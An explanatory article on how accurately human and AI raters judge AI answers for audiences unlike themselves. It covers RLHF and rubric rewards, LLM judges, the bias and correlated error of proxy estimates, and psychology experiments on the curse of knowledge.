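# How accurately raters of AI output judge for an audience unlike themselves

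## What it means to rate an AI answer for somebody else

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned to write from a large amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Learning from text alone does not make a model a good assistant, so developers train it further. People or other AI models rate its answers, and the developers adjust it to produce more of what the raters favoured. Developers also use ratings to compare finished models and to decide whether one is ready for the public.

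Very often the rater is not the person who needs the answer. Contractors may rate replies to questions that strangers typed, and physicians may decide whether an explanation would suit patients they will never meet. A proxy rater is a person or AI model that judges an output as somebody else would, or predicts how well it would work for somebody else. The target audience is the people meant to read and use the output.

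A patient might come home with an antibiotic and ask a chatbot how to take it. The chatbot replies, "Take one capsule every six hours on an empty stomach." A doctor hired by the developer to rate the reply gives it full marks for clarity. The doctor understands "an empty stomach" to mean at least an hour before food or two hours after it, but the patient may think it means "when I feel hungry". If so, the doctor's mark is too high, and neither the doctor nor the developer can tell.

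### From ratings to training

Ratings are usually used to change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call RLHF the dominant approach to fitting LLMs to human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early and influential version for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

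OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers. They first wrote good answers themselves, and the team trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. Then, for each prompt (the text a user types), the labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair records which of two answers a labeler preferred.

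On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training adjusts the numbers so that the gap between two answers matches the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, the labeler would pick it about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%.

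In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. The labelers' beliefs about users, right or wrong, therefore shape answers that no labeler saw. If doctors regularly prefer the terse reply about the antibiotic to one that spells out the hours, the reward model will learn that preference and the chatbot will become terser, perhaps on other subjects too.

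A newer method replaces the comparison with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had an LLM write 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine or science, working from a reference answer, and label each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. It then used the rubrics directly as the reward in training. Whoever writes a rubric decides what will serve the reader before seeing the answers to be scored, and a mistaken item affects the score of every answer to that question.

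### Where the proxy comes in

Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted. In the written instructions for the final evaluations, helpfulness included "writing in clear language" and answering "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". For borderline cases, however, the guiding principle was to ask "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant who was trying to help with the task. A labeler answering that question imagines being the user but still judges with his or her own knowledge and taste, rather than guessing what someone else intended.

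The InstructGPT team wrote that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", and that the labelers could not see the contexts in which a prompt or an output would appear. The team at one stage also asked labelers to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took "too much speculation" about how people would end up using the text. Sometimes the person who writes the prompt is not the intended reader either. In one sample prompt from the InstructGPT paper's appendix, an adult wants a passage put "in plain terms that a second grader could understand". A contractor would judge the result for a child of seven or eight without having met the child or the adult.

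AI evaluation has continued to use proxies since InstructGPT. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a standard test of how well AI models handle conversations about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and it comprises 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. The criteria cover, for example, which facts a reply must include and "avoiding technical jargon", according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). An LLM, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the total for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible. The National Law Review lists seven themes in the test, including "expertise-tailored communication", which means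 fitting the reply to a layperson or a clinician.

A physician decides what a patient needs from the reply, and a model checks whether the reply provides it. There isn't always a real patient to consult, because OpenAI produced the conversations partly by machine and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, with invented laypeople and clinicians as the users.

OpenAI has since extended the method. More than 80 licensed mental health experts contributed to the benchmark announced in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company's safety documentation for two current models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on each of the two tests. For *HealthBench Professional*, by contrast, physicians wrote the rubrics for conversations with clinicians, so the rater has much the same training as the audience.

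The cheapest proxy is an LLM judge, a language model that rates in place of a human. Some researchers describe the audience to the judge. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) has it rate a text from 1, "requires expert background knowledge", to 5, "readable to the general population". *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) instructs its judge to mark down technical language that "a typical patient would struggle to follow". Others have the model play a member of the audience. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) opened their prompts with "If you were" and a description, such as "a patient with no medical training", then gave the model a hospital discharge summary to interpret.

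Such play-acting can feed straight into training. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, trained a model to answer health misinformation for readers of low, medium or high health literacy, which is the ability to find, understand and use information about health. They calculated the reward as

r = α · r_read + (1 − α) · r_pref.

The first part, r_read, is a score from a readability formula, which uses surface features such as sentence and word length. The second, r_pref, is a rating from 1 to 5 by an LLM that plays a reader at the chosen level. α sets the balance between the two. Song and colleagues say they used a simulated reader because human annotators cost money and no suitable public data existed.

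### Three questions that sound alike

A developer who wants to know whether the reply about the antibiotic is good can ask the doctor at least three questions, each with a different standard for a correct answer.

The question "Do you find this clear?" involves no proxy, because raters answer for themselves. Their answers can hardly be wrong unless they are careless or polite, and they are direct judgments if the raters belong to the target audience. A doctor who finds a reply clear is right that it is clear to him or her, but a developer who then treats that rating as evidence about patients is making a mistake. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked laypeople a question of this kind about AI replies: "Is it easy to read and understand?"

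A doctor who is asked "Would a lay reader like it?" has to predict how patients would rate the reply. The patients' own ratings determine whether the prediction is right, so the developer can collect them and see how close the doctor came. Since one patient will like a short reply and another will find it curt, the correct prediction is a share or an average, and it depends on which patients the developer has in mind. If the doctor pictures a retired teacher and the developer pictures a newly arrived immigrant, the doctor is predicting the ratings of different patients from the ones the developer meant.

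"Would a lay reader understand it?" also asks for a prediction, but checking it requires a comprehension test, not patients' opinions. Such a test measures what a reader has understood through questions, free recall, restatement or a task. For the antibiotic, one question could be enough: "You finish lunch at one o'clock. When is the earliest you can take the next capsule, if the six hours are already up?" The right answer is three o'clock. A patient can like the reply, call it clear and still answer "straight away", while another can find a longer reply tedious and get the time right. The doctor might therefore predict correctly what patients like but misjudge what they understand.

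Readers can seem to understand a text, or say they do, without understanding it. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions, the description of a simulated patient with low health literacy includes misreading dosing intervals and hiding confusion "through nodding or agreeing". A rater who relied on the nodding would misjudge what that patient understood. Ma and colleagues separated understanding from opinion in their survey of human readers, with eight questions on the information in a discharge summary and two on how difficult the readers found it. *JRE-L* (2025), which describes a system that writes science journalism, first asked an LLM how readable an article was. It then switched to having a smaller model read the article and explain its key terms, and used the quality of those notes to judge the writing. The second method is closer to a test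 than to an opinion, though the reader is still a machine.

Many rating tasks combine separate questions into one score. Song and colleagues' simulated readers gave a single rating for accessibility, clarity and helpfulness. It is hard to judge whether such a rating is accurate, because nobody has specified whether it should match what patients report or what they can do.

### Experts and strangers

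The doctor in the example differs from the patient in two respects, and it is easy to notice only one of them.

A doctor rating an AI answer meant for patients knows more medicine than they do. The doctor has used phrases like "every six hours" and "on an empty stomach" thousands of times, so it takes effort to read them as a newcomer would. People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it or will understand it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

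A doctor who rates replies for an AI company also knows less about the patient than she does. The patient knows that she works nights, missed this morning's capsule and has just eaten, and she wants to find out whether to take one now or wait. Her own doctor might know some of this or could ask, but the rater sees only her typed question and can't ask for more. A reply that is clear to everybody may still be no use to her.

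Replacing the doctor with a layperson deals with the difference in medical knowledge, but the rater still isn't the person who needs the answer. The lay raters in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* judged replies to other people's posts on a medical forum, and one of their questions was whether the advice gave "clear steps you could take". They may well have known as little medicine as the people who wrote the posts, but they did not have the symptoms and were not going to take the steps. The physicians in *HealthBench Professional* share the audience's expertise, but a physician who reviews a colleague's conversation may still not know what the colleague meant to do with the answer.

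An LLM judge has both problems. Telling it to think like a patient with no medical training does not remove its medical knowledge, and a sentence or two of description gives it little information about any actual patient's daily life. *JRE-L* uses a smaller model with weaker reading skills to try to reduce the first problem. Only tests on people can show whether such a model has trouble with the same words as a person with little background knowledge.

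### Wrong about how many, or wrong about which

Suppose the developer has two replies about the antibiotic. The short one is the reply above, and the long one reads, "Take one capsule four times a day, about six hours apart, at least an hour before you eat or two hours after." The developer gives each reply to a large group of patients, asks them the question about lunch, and has two doctors predict the results. The figures in this example are invented.

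| | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who answered correctly | 55% | 40% |
| First doctor's prediction | 80% | 65% |
| Second doctor's prediction | 48% | 52% |

The first doctor makes an error in level, which means misjudging how many people will understand a text. Both predictions are 25 points too high, but the doctor correctly picks the long reply as the better one. The second doctor's predictions are much closer, off by 7 and 12 points, but this doctor makes an error in order, which means misjudging which of two texts people will understand better.

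Which doctor is more useful depends on the decision. A developer who only needs to choose between the replies should listen to the first. A hospital that will hand out a text only if three quarters of patients understand it should listen to the second, because the first doctor's estimate of 80% would lead it to approve the long reply by mistake, while the second doctor's estimate would have ruled it out.

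Training on comparisons depends mostly on how the rater orders the replies. The formula for InstructGPT's reward model contains only the difference between two scores, so a doctor who overrates every reply by the same amount does no damage. But a doctor who forgets that patients don't share the profession's shorthand may overrate the replies that use it more than the others. Suppose the correct predictions are 55% for a long reply and 40% for a short one that uses shorthand. If the doctor overestimates the first by 10 points and the second by 40, the predictions become 65% and 80%, and the reward model will learn to prefer the worse reply.

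Song and colleagues' system depends on both kinds of judgment. Before training, it kept only background material that the simulated reader had rated 3 or higher out of 5, so the absolute rating mattered. During training, it compared several replies to the same post, so only the differences between ratings mattered. If the simulated reader rated everything one point too high, the comparisons would not change, but the initial filter would let through material that real readers would have rated 2, the mark for text they find unhelpful or confusing.

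## Theory: a proxy judgment as an estimate with measurable error

If a doctor predicts that 80% of patients will understand a leaflet and 55% do, the prediction is 25 percentage points too high. One case can't show whether this doctor always guesses high, was careless that afternoon, or shares a mistaken belief with every colleague on the ward. A second opinion helps against carelessness but not against a shared belief, so a developer deciding how many raters to hire needs to know which kind of error the raters are making. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical tool to tell these errors apart.

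### Estimating a share that nobody has seen

Imagine asking every member of a group for a direct judgment of a text, recording 1 for yes and 0 for no, and taking the average. If the question is "Do you find this comment toxic?", the average is the share of the group that does. If a comprehension test takes the place of the question, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average is the share that understands the text. Amin and colleagues write this target as

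f*(x, g) = the average of Y over all members of group g,

where x is the text and Y is one member's answer.

A proxy rater estimates f* without observing it. A researcher who tests twenty readers is also estimating f*, because a different twenty would give a somewhat different share. Both can therefore be scored on how far their estimates tend to be from f*. Amin and colleagues think the usual comparison of human and AI raters confuses two tasks, because it treats people as sources of their own opinions and LLMs as predictors of an average. A woman who predicts what percentage of women would call a comment toxic is also predicting an average, and her own reaction is only one data point.

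The mean squared error (MSE) measures how far estimates are from the truth. It is the squared gap between estimate and truth, averaged over many possible raters. A gap of 20 percentage points counts as 0.20² = 0.04. Taking the square root of the MSE converts it back to percentage points.

### What more raters can and cannot fix

Suppose k proxies each predict the share for the same text and the developer averages their predictions. The error of that average is

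MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

The bias, μ, is the amount by which proxies of this kind overestimate or underestimate on average. The variance, V, measures how widely individual proxies scatter around their average. The correlation, γ, measures how similar their remaining errors are after subtracting the bias. It is 0 if one proxy's remaining error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all of them miss by the same amount.

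Only the last term contains k, and the reason is a matter of counting. Each of the k proxies contributes its own variance V, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of proxies contributes the error they share, γV. Averaging divides the whole sum by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Averaging more proxies reduces their individual noise, because the number of proxies grows more slowly than k². The shared error remains because the number of pairs grows about as fast as k². The average also keeps the bias, since every prediction contains it. Amin and colleagues attribute the shared error among people to common norms, media and habits of thought.

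In this invented example, 55% of lay readers understand a text explaining a blood test. Proxies overestimate that share by 20 percentage points on average. Their errors have a standard deviation of 25 points (a variance of 0.0625), and the correlation between different proxies' errors is 0.3.

| Proxies averaged | Squared bias | Shared error | Individual noise | Total error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
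| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01875 | 0.04375 | 0.1025 | 32 points |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01875 | 0.00875 | 0.0675 | 26 points |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0.01875 | 0 | 0.0588 | 24 points |

The developer could instead test readers drawn at random from the audience. Their average has no bias, and its error is 0.55 × 0.45 / n, or 0.2475/n for n readers. With one reader the error is 0.2475, far worse than with one proxy. A single reader either passes or fails, so the estimate is 100% or 0% and misses the true 55% by at least 45 points. Two readers still do slightly worse than one proxy, and three do better. With five readers the error is 0.0495, and no number of these proxies can get it that low.

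*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a predictor as worth r respondents if its mean squared error equals that of r people chosen at random. In the example, one proxy is worth 2.4 tested readers, and an unlimited number of proxies is worth 4.2. If the bias disappeared and nothing else changed, the unlimited number would be worth 13. This developer would therefore gain far more from less biased proxies than from additional ones.

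LLMs make it easy to add raters, which makes the error that raters share more important. Bang and colleagues had sixteen models predict the answers to 961 survey questions. Each model was as informative as between 6 and 23 human respondents. If their errors had been unrelated, all sixteen together would have been as informative as 207 respondents, but the best combination matched only 25. When the strongest model missed by more than five points, the second strongest erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between the two was poor evidence that either was right.

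If bias is ignored, the same arithmetic gives the number of independent raters equivalent to a correlated panel: k / (1 + (k − 1)γ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. These judges chose answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong, and were not asked to predict an audience's judgments. The results are therefore evidence about the correlation between models, but not about how biased a model is when it judges for lay readers.

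Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, describe a school that wants to know what share of its students can answer a new test question and has an LLM play the students. In their illustration, the true share is 40%, but the simulated students succeed 60% of the time. By about 18 simulated students, the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) no longer includes 40%, and adding more simulated students only narrows it around the wrong number.

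### Where the bias comes from

Amin and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. A rater first has to picture the group, and may picture the wrong people. The rater then has to turn that picture into a number, and may go wrong there too, for example by projecting his or her own reactions onto others. Because the formula squares the sum, two errors in the same direction cost more than they would separately:

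(μ₁ + μ₂)² = μ₁² + μ₂² + 2μ₁μ₂.

The bias of 0.20 in the blood-test example might consist of 0.12 from picturing readers with more schooling than the real ones have, and 0.08 from underestimating how hard even those imagined readers would find the text. Squaring the total bias gives 0.04, whereas squaring the two parts separately and adding them gives only 0.0208.

Amin and colleagues expect this bias to be largest when people judge for a group they don't belong to, because a rater's social circle influences both whom he pictures and how he interprets what he reads. A man predicting how women would judge a remark about harassment may think of too few of the women who would object most, and then also apply his own higher threshold for objecting. They argue that in an LLM the two parts of the bias arise at different stages of training and may not shift judgments in the same direction. The argument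 is plausible, but their experiments measured only the total bias.

### Comparing two answers

A developer who only has to choose between two answers can tolerate some bias. If μ_A and μ_B are the biases for answers A and B, then on average

predicted lead of B = true lead of B + (μ_B − μ_A).

Equal biases cancel when two replies are compared, however large they are, which is why the first doctor in the antibiotic example still picked the better reply. Unequal biases can reverse the ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45% of readers understand A and 65% understand B, but A contains abbreviations that the proxies read without noticing. The proxies predict 75% for A and 72% for B, overestimating A by 30 points and B by 7. This 23-point difference in bias is larger than B's true lead of 20 points, so the developer chooses A.

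A bigger panel would not correct this choice. A single proxy might put B ahead by chance, and averaging over many proxies makes that less likely. Knowing that these proxies overestimate by 18.5 points on average would not be enough either, because subtracting 18.5 from both predictions still leaves A three points ahead. The developer would have to know the bias for each answer.

Bias cancelled only partly in *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), which had six LLMs predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 opinion questions. Of the variance in the models' errors, 58% was common to all six, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries on the same question. Even so, the average error fell only from 19.9 points for a single country to 16.6 for a difference between two, because each model's own errors and the part of the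 shared error that varied by country remained. These comparisons were also between audiences on the same question. A developer comparing two answers for one audience needs the bias to be the same for both answers, and the abbreviations in A are the sort of thing that would make it differ.

### A test on toxic comments

Amin and colleagues tested the framework largely on data from Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. Duan and colleagues chose 120 comments from social networks, half directed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the least toxic, middle and most toxic thirds of a larger collection. They recruited 546 people in the United States to give direct judgments. Each person rated 24 comments on a five-step scale from very healthy to very toxic, and at least 50 women and 50 men rated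 each comment. The share of women who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the true figure for women, and likewise for men.

Another 258 people acted as proxies, estimating what percentage of women, of men, or of each group would rate a comment as toxic or very toxic. Some judged for their own gender (in-group proxies) and some for the other (out-group proxies).

When every rating cost the same, the proxies did worse than direct judgments at every budget. Their estimates varied less than individual opinions do, but their bias outweighed that advantage. They did worse even with one rating per comment, where the proxy did better in the blood-test example. The likely reason is that a proxy helps more when opinion is divided. The readers in the example split almost evenly, while on some of these comments almost everyone agreed. About 98% of women found one insulting comment toxic, so a single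 woman's rating would almost always be close to the right answer.

Proxies also beat direct judgments when the target group was expensive to reach. If an in-group rating cost ten times as much as an out-group one, ten out-group proxies came closer to the truth than one direct judgment for the same money. In-group proxies were less biased than out-group ones, and out-group proxies improved when raters had to estimate for men and women side by side. On small budgets, Duan and colleagues got the best estimates by adding a few direct judgments to correct the proxies.

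Amin and colleagues found that human proxies, on average, underestimated how many people would call a comment toxic. Duan and colleagues found that proxies underestimated this number for toxic comments and overestimated it for healthy ones. Both can be true, because the two errors offset each other in an average over all the comments. Predictions that cluster near the middle may still leave the comments in roughly the right order, but they narrow the gaps between comments, so individual noise will reverse more pairs.

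The theory does not explain well why the in-group advantage was uneven. Error rose sharply when women predicted men's judgments and less when men predicted women's. Yet Amin and colleagues use men judging for women as their example of how the two parts of the bias reinforce each other.

### What the LLMs did

Amin and colleagues asked LLMs the same percentage question, with the same definitions of toxicity. For every gender group, a single estimate from any of the three GPT models in their main comparison had a lower error than a single human proxy's estimate. The models' estimates were less biased than the human proxies' and varied much less, though some models overestimated toxicity. For women's judgments, a single LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of 3 to 5 direct judgments.

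The choice of model mattered a good deal. Some models did worse than human proxies, and a larger model was not always better than a smaller one from another family. Repeated answers from one model helped little, as the formula predicts when the scatter is already small. Mixing models from different families helped modestly, but the mixture was often worse than the best single model. All the models in the study are older than GPT-6.

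Two versions of Google's Gemma 3, each with 12 billion parameters, show the trade-off between bias and variance. The version trained only on text had a bias of 0.9 points and a variance of 0.033. The version trained further to follow instructions had a variance of about 0.001 but a bias of 9.8 points. The versions with further training generally had lower total error on a single estimate, but averaging several estimates can't remove the bias they gained.

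Turning on an LLM's reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, could make the estimates worse. Amin and colleagues read some of these steps and found models assessing whether a comment met the definition of toxicity, instead of predicting how many people would say it did. In response to a comment that called all men trash, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote that non-binary people were not the comment's target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, when 89% actually did.

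Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, so whether it did harm depended on where the model started. It helped a smaller Qwen3 model, whose average prediction for non-binary people was 79% against a true average of 63%, but hurt the 32-billion-parameter model, whose average was already 61%. A developer therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will make a model's predictions about an audience better or worse.

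### Rarer and narrower groups

Amin and colleagues recruited the non-binary participants themselves and found only about 15 direct raters per comment, compared with more than 50 for women and for men. With 15 raters and evenly divided opinion, the "true" share is uncertain by about 13 points, so small differences between estimators for this group mean little. LLM error was slightly higher for non-binary raters than for men and women.

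To cover a wider range of groups, Amin and colleagues used DICES-350, a collection of chatbot conversations, each with more than 100 direct judgments of whether the chatbot's reply was safe. It contains no human proxy judgments, so it can show where LLMs get worse but not whether people would do better. All 16 models made larger errors as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups. But several models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with no more than a high-school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent these young men well. The amount of training data about a group probably affects accuracy more than the number of traits used to define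 the group.

A low error does not prove that a model can tell groups apart, since the model may mostly be predicting how toxic a comment would seem to anybody. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether raters could predict which comments two groups would rate differently. For women and men, the predicted and actual differences had a correlation of 0.27 for in-group human proxies and 0.34 for the best LLM, a gap that chance could explain. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for the human proxies but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the LLMs. A rater that estimates a group's average more accurately than another rater can therefore be worse at predicting how that group differs from others, which matters to a developer who wants to fit an answer to one audience.

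### Opinions are easier to predict than understanding

The error formula applies to comprehension as well as toxicity, because a test result can replace an opinion. The figure of 3 to 5 direct judgments does not apply to comprehension. Fifty direct judgments give a good estimate of how many people find a comment toxic, but 50 patients who call a leaflet clear don't show how many would take the medicine correctly. The toxicity proxies were also ordinary readers of ordinary comments, without the specialist knowledge that a doctor has to set aside when judging for patients.

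Research on exam questions comes closer to measuring comprehension, because researchers can compare the estimates with how real students performed. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, along with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.28 with rankings based on student performance. The average was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and 0.13 for the medical exam. GPT-5, the newest model in the group, scored 0.34, below GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

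The models misjudged how hard the questions were overall, as well as their order of difficulty. The advanced ones generally rated the questions as easier than students had found them. They also agreed with one another more than with the students, which is another instance of shared error. Telling a model to think like a weak, average or strong student had erratic effects, and averaging its predictions over these roles raised the correlation only to 0.35.

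## Laboratory experiments on predicting what other people know

A doctor who rates a reply about an antibiotic already knows things the audience may not, as did the models that judged exam questions with the answers in front of them. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied this situation by giving some people a piece of knowledge, asking them to predict how people without it will do, and comparing the predictions with the results.

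Participants in these experiments usually show the curse of knowledge, which means they overestimate how much of what they know is also known to others. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes this from the illusion of transparency, in which speakers overestimate how easily others can see what they think or intend. For example, a doctor shows the curse of knowledge by assuming that patients know what counts as an empty stomach, and the illusion of transparency by writing "be careful with this one" and expecting patients to work out that it means "don't drink alcohol". Raters seldom wrote the reply they are judging, so the curse of knowledge is the bigger concern for them.

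### Tappers and traders

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, asked some participants to pick a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name 50% of the songs, but listeners named only three of 120, or 2.5%, according to *Tappers and Listeners*, an online note from The Pastor's Workshop. Newton's study was a dissertation that most people know from short retellings like this one, so its figures deserve less weight than those from published papers.

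The tappers greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognize the songs, but the game was an extreme case because tapping removes the melody, which the tapper still hears in his or her head. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about whether tappers can predict which songs are easier to recognize, since listeners succeeded in only three of 120 attempts and success rates hardly differed between songs. Hearing the tune may not account for the whole overestimate. Few people have ever played this game, so someone who didn't know the tune might also have guessed too high. To measure how much the knowledge contributes, an experimenter has to ask people without it to make the same prediction.

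In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) asked people to predict the forecasts of others who had less information. They first gave 51 business students an investment report on each of eight real companies, with earnings per share for 1970 to 1979, and had them forecast the 1980 earnings. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and guessed the first group's average forecast. Guesses within 10% of that average earned money, so the second group had a financial reason to disregard the extra figure.

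They couldn't do it. Camerer and colleagues described their guesses with a simple formula:

informed guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × outsiders' forecast.

A w of 0 means the informed person has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and a w of 1 means he or she assumes that the outsiders had it too. If the outsiders forecast $2.00 and the company went on to earn $3.00, an informed student who guesses that they forecast $2.40 has a w of 0.4. The students' average guesses lay between the two extremes. Another 31 students made the same guess without seeing the 1980 earnings. Their answers scattered randomly around the correct figure, so the bias appeared only when students knew more than the people whose forecasts they were predicting.

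The report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, shows how this might happen. It mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. The outsiders met this remark among many others and had no particular reason to pick it out. But to a student who knows that earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66, the remark looks like an obvious clue, and it seems certain that the outsiders would have added the 30 cents back. Similarly, a doctor reading a chatbot's reply may notice a hint about food that a patient would miss.

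This kind of bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose outsiders forecast $2.00 for company A and $2.20 for company B, and A then earns $3.00 and B only $1.80. With a w of 0.4 for both, the pull towards the truth raises the informed person's guess of the outsiders' forecast to $2.40 for A and lowers it to $2.04 for B, which reverses the outsiders' ranking. Camerer and colleagues expected something similar wherever experts price goods for a public that knows less. Wine tasters or cinema owners judging in advance what will sell, for example, would price the good items too high and the bad ones too low.

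### Expertise that took years to acquire

Neither the tappers nor the traders were experts, and the traders had learned their extra information only minutes earlier. In 1999 Pamela Hinds studied people with different levels of real experience. She asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long beginners would take to learn tasks on a mobile phone, then a fairly new device, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to Breanne Dyck's account for OpenSesame, an online-training company, experts underestimated the time, and the more expert they were, the more they underestimated it.

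Hinds's task is more like rating than the other two are, because the beginners had instructions to work from. The experts had to predict how well the beginners would do after being taught, as a doctor does when predicting how well patients will understand a leaflet.

### The right order at the wrong level

Most research on the curse of knowledge has measured only errors in level. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) measured level and order separately in four experiments with university students.

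The researchers used 40 trivia questions that 100 other students had already answered. The share of those students who answered correctly ranged from 2% to 89% across questions and averaged 44%. In the first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through the whole list three times.

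| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for others | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation of estimates with true difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As the students learned the answers, their estimates rose further above the true 44%, and they became slightly worse at judging which questions were harder. Both changes were small compared with how much the students had learned. Strict marking may also explain part of the overestimate. Tullis and Feder counted an answer as correct only if it was spelled correctly, and the estimators may not have allowed for misspellings.

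Tullis and Feder's second experiment addresses that objection by never revealing the answers to a random half of the questions. According to their fitted model, when students saw the answers, they overestimated what others knew by about 6 points in the first round and 10 in the third, compared with less than a point in every round when they didn't. The marking was equally strict for both halves, so it can't explain the difference.

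Knowing the answers made the students worse at judging how many people would know something but better at judging which of two things more people would know. In the first round, the correlation was about 0.55 for questions with answers and 0.44 for questions without. By the third round, it was about 0.50 and 0.40. An answer contains information about how hard its question is. Someone who can't name the capital of Burkina Faso learns from the answer, Ouagadougou, that few others could have named it either. Going over the same questions again reduced some of the advantage of seeing the answers, and it made the students' ranking less accurate even for questions whose answers they never saw.

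If estimates and true difficulties both follow bell curves, a person whose estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true difficulties picks the easier of two random questions about two times in three. But the trivia questions were fairly easy to order, because they ranged from things almost nobody knew to things almost everybody knew, with a standard deviation of 25 points in true difficulty. Two replies to the same patient will usually be much closer in difficulty. If the standard deviation were 10 points and the scatter in raters' estimates stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.23, and a single rater would pick the better reply 57% of the time.

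### Why knowledge gets in the way

Many psychologists think that people start from what they themselves know, adjust towards the other person's point of view, and stop too early. They think the first step is automatic but adjusting takes effort. The traders' guesses fit this account well, since they fell partway between the truth and the outsiders' forecast.

Another explanation is that people mistake fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, for a sign that the question is easy for everybody. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* describes two experiments that favour this explanation. Researchers taught some children familiar answers to factual questions and others unfamiliar answers to the same questions, then asked how many of their peers would know them. Only the children who had learned familiar answers gave biased estimates. Both groups had an answer to start from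 and adjust away from, so anchoring alone would have biased both.

Experts may also forget the steps by which they learned. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that as a skill becomes automatic, people lose awareness of how to break it down, which can make a great expert a worse teacher. Hinds's results, as Dyck reports them, count against this explanation for the phone task. The experts divided the task into as many steps as the beginners did, but misjudged how hard each step would be. However, saving a voicemail takes only a few steps. A surgeon or a tax lawyer seems more likely to lose sight of some of the hundreds of steps behind an ordinary judgment.

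Tullis and Feder doubt that a failure to set aside their own knowledge explains why students got worse at ranking questions by difficulty. They measured how much each student's estimates depended on whether and how quickly the student could answer, and how well those two signals tracked true difficulty. In the first experiment, according to their fitted model, the dependence fell from 0.57 to 0.30 over three rounds, while the usefulness of the signals fell from 0.48 to 0.29. The students relied too much on their own experience at first, but by the end they relied on it about as much as was justified. Their rankings still got worse because they had nothing better to use instead. Tullis and Feder think that people who know a subject lack good information about people who don't.

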